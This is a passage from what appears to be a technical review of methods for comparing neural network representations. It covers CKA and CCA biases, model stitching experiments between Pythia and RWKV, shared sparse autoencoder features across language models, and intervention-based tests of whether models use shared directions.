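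Variance may be a systematically misleading guide to importance. In *Representation Biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that networks tend to represent simple features, such as those nearly linear in the input, more strongly and consistently than complex ones. This can happen even when both matter equally for the task. Two networks could therefore get a high CKA or distance correlation from the simple features they share, while differing in complex features that contribute much to their performance. CCA does not favour strong directions in this way, but using it on a full layer requires more inputs, and the principal components that researchers discard so they can use fewer inputs may be the ones that carry the complex features.

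### Stitching one model to another

Stitching tests whether one model can use another's activations. Researchers run the first layers of model A, convert their output with a fitted map, and pass it to the later layers of model B. If the combined model performs well, B's later layers can use the converted activations from A. In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) trace the method to Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi, who joined image classifiers through a linear map and measured the loss on the original task.

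Unlike CCA, stitching measures how the map's errors affect the output of the later layers. If B's output depends only on s, a map that recovers 10u and misses s explains 99% of the variance in (s, 10u), but the stitched model fails. The stitched model works with a map that recovers only s, even though that map explains 1% of the variance.

But successful stitching does not show that the models represent the same information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found that stitching could succeed between networks trained for different tasks and between images and birdsong recordings, as Kotama and colleagues report. It even worked when random points arranged in clusters replaced the first network's activations.

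A classifier with ten classes illustrates the last case. Suppose each class has its own cluster of random points, and the ten cluster centres are linearly independent. A linear map can then send each centre to any chosen position in model B's layer, such as B's average activation for that class. B's later layers will classify the converted points correctly if the clusters are tight enough. The points share only the grouping into classes with B, much like the representations that Basile and colleagues shuffled within classes.

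How researchers fit the map also matters. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* shows that a map trained to make the stitched model do well on the task can make distant layers look similar by producing activations that B would never produce itself. Fitting the map to reproduce B's own activations for the same inputs avoids much of this problem, and Balogh and Jelasity found that it gave a better balance between structural and functional similarity.

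### Joining two frozen language models

Kotama and colleagues joined two frozen language models with different designs, the transformer Pythia and the recurrent model RWKV, which carries a fixed-size state from token to token. They chose versions that would be easy to connect, each with 32 layers, 4,096 units per layer and the same tokenizer. Both had also learned from the same large collection of English text.

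An adapter, a small set of networks, connects the two models by converting each model's activations to a common space and back. The researchers trained it to preserve each model's activations through this conversion and to place the two models' vectors for the same token close together in the common space. On new text, the correlation between the two sets of vectors was 0.901 after subtracting each unit's average, and it fell to 0.000 when the researchers shuffled the tokens.

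This figure is the result of training the adapter to make the models agree, not a canonical correlation. Without the adapter, linear CKA between layers at the same position averaged only 0.05. The models were still linearly related, since in five of the layers, linear maps fitted on some tokens explained about half of the variance in the other model's activations on different tokens. The common space lost much of the detail. Averaged over all layers, the adapter explained 56% of the variance when it predicted Pythia's activations from RWKV's, and 59% in the other direction.

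The researchers then ran the first layers of one model, converted the activations once, and ran the remaining layers of the other model on the result. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions where guessing would get about 25% right. On their own, Pythia scored 81.0% and RWKV 67.0%.

| Layers run in the first model | RWKV to Pythia: variance explained | RWKV to Pythia: accuracy | Pythia to RWKV: variance explained | Pythia to RWKV: accuracy |
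|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.570 | 70.9% | 0.552 | 69.2% |
| 9 | 0.555 | 67.7% | 0.517 | 64.6% |
| 17 | 0.575 | 54.5% | 0.604 | 68.0% |
| 25 | 0.567 | 51.1% | 0.608 | 69.9% |

As the connection from RWKV to Pythia moves deeper, accuracy falls by almost 20 points, but the share of variance explained hardly changes. A similarity score for the activations would not have predicted this drop. Every combination was also significantly less accurate than Pythia alone, both on SciQ and on a second set of science questions.

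The receiving layers improved the answers by processing the converted activations further. When Kotama and colleagues stopped Pythia after five layers and took its answer directly, it scored 30.5% on SciQ. When they instead passed the converted activations from those five layers to RWKV, the score was 69.2%.

The adapter itself causes some of the drop in accuracy, so the drop does not measure how differently the two models compute. When the researchers sent Pythia's own activations through the adapter and back into Pythia after five layers, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 74.8%. The combined models also predicted the next token in Wikipedia articles much worse than either original. With the connection after five layers, their perplexities (lower is better) were 94 and 45, compared with 11 for RWKV and 16 for Pythia. Part of this failure is probably due to the adapter's narrow training data, which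 contained only short instructions and responses. A linear map fitted on Wikipedia text reduced the 45 to 22.

Kotama and colleagues also describe a study by Zhang and Xin (2026) that found a larger gap between how well a map predicts a model's activations and how well the model works with the predicted ones. A linear map between small Pythia models explained 88% of the variance in the receiving model's activations after normalisation, but replacing the model's activations with the converted ones lowered its performance on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

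### Do matched features have the same effects?

Sparse autoencoders allow a finer comparison than one between whole layers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and many of these features respond to a recognisable topic or word. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own maps into and out of the dictionary, but a given feature number is meant to refer to the same feature in all four.

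The features' activations matched well across models, with a median correlation of 0.785 even when active features were selected separately for each model. Written descriptions of the features also transferred. Most scores for how well the descriptions fitted the features' activations had correlations of about 0.9 across models, but a score for faithfulness, which concerns a feature's effect on the model's output, had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46.

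Ognev and colleagues then compared two more scores, one for how a feature relates to the input and one for how it relates to the output. The average correlation across models was 0.52 for the input score and 0.48 for the output score. The output result shows that features with a strong effect in one model tend to have a strong effect in another, but the effects could still differ, since a feature could strongly promote different words in two models.

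Ognev and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the features. Raising the same feature in different models promoted overlapping sets of words, with far more overlap than for mismatched features, and steered all the models towards the same concept. But the agreement was well below perfect, and features that only detected a particular token did not steer the models. They conclude that the functional match is partial and that they have not established causal equivalence for individual features.

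The agreement in a feature's effects on the models' outputs is better evidence than the correlation of 0.785 that the models have something in common. The training aligned the activations by requiring each model's features to reconstruct the other models' activations too, but it did not require a feature to have the same effect on each model's output.

### What an intervention adds

A correlation shows that an activation changes along with something else. An intervention changes the activation and observes what happens next, so it can show whether the network uses it. To test whether two models use a shared direction in the same way, researchers could proceed as follows:

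1. Fit CCA on some inputs and keep a pair of canonical variates whose correlation holds on new inputs.
2. In each model, remove the variate from the layer. This takes more than setting one weight to zero, because many units may be correlated with the variate. Regressing every unit on the variate and subtracting the prediction removes all linear trace of it.
3. Run the later layers and record how the outputs change for each input.
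4. Repeat with random directions that carry the same variance, to see how much damage any change of that size does.
5. Compare the changes between the two models, input by input.

The two linear networks with hidden units (s, 10u) get a perfect CCA score because their hidden units are identical. But the first outputs s and the second outputs u, so removing s from the hidden units would reduce the first network's output to zero and leave the second's unchanged.

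Removing a variate can also damage a network by creating activations that never occurred in training. A less disruptive test replaces the variate's value for one input with its value for another. For example, if both models encode the brightness of a photograph, researchers could replace the brightness value in each model's layer with the value from a different photograph and leave the rest of the layer unchanged. If the two models' outputs then change in the same way across many pairs of photographs, this is good evidence that their later layers use brightness in the same way. Showing that the models also compute brightness by the same steps would require similar interventions in the earlier layers.
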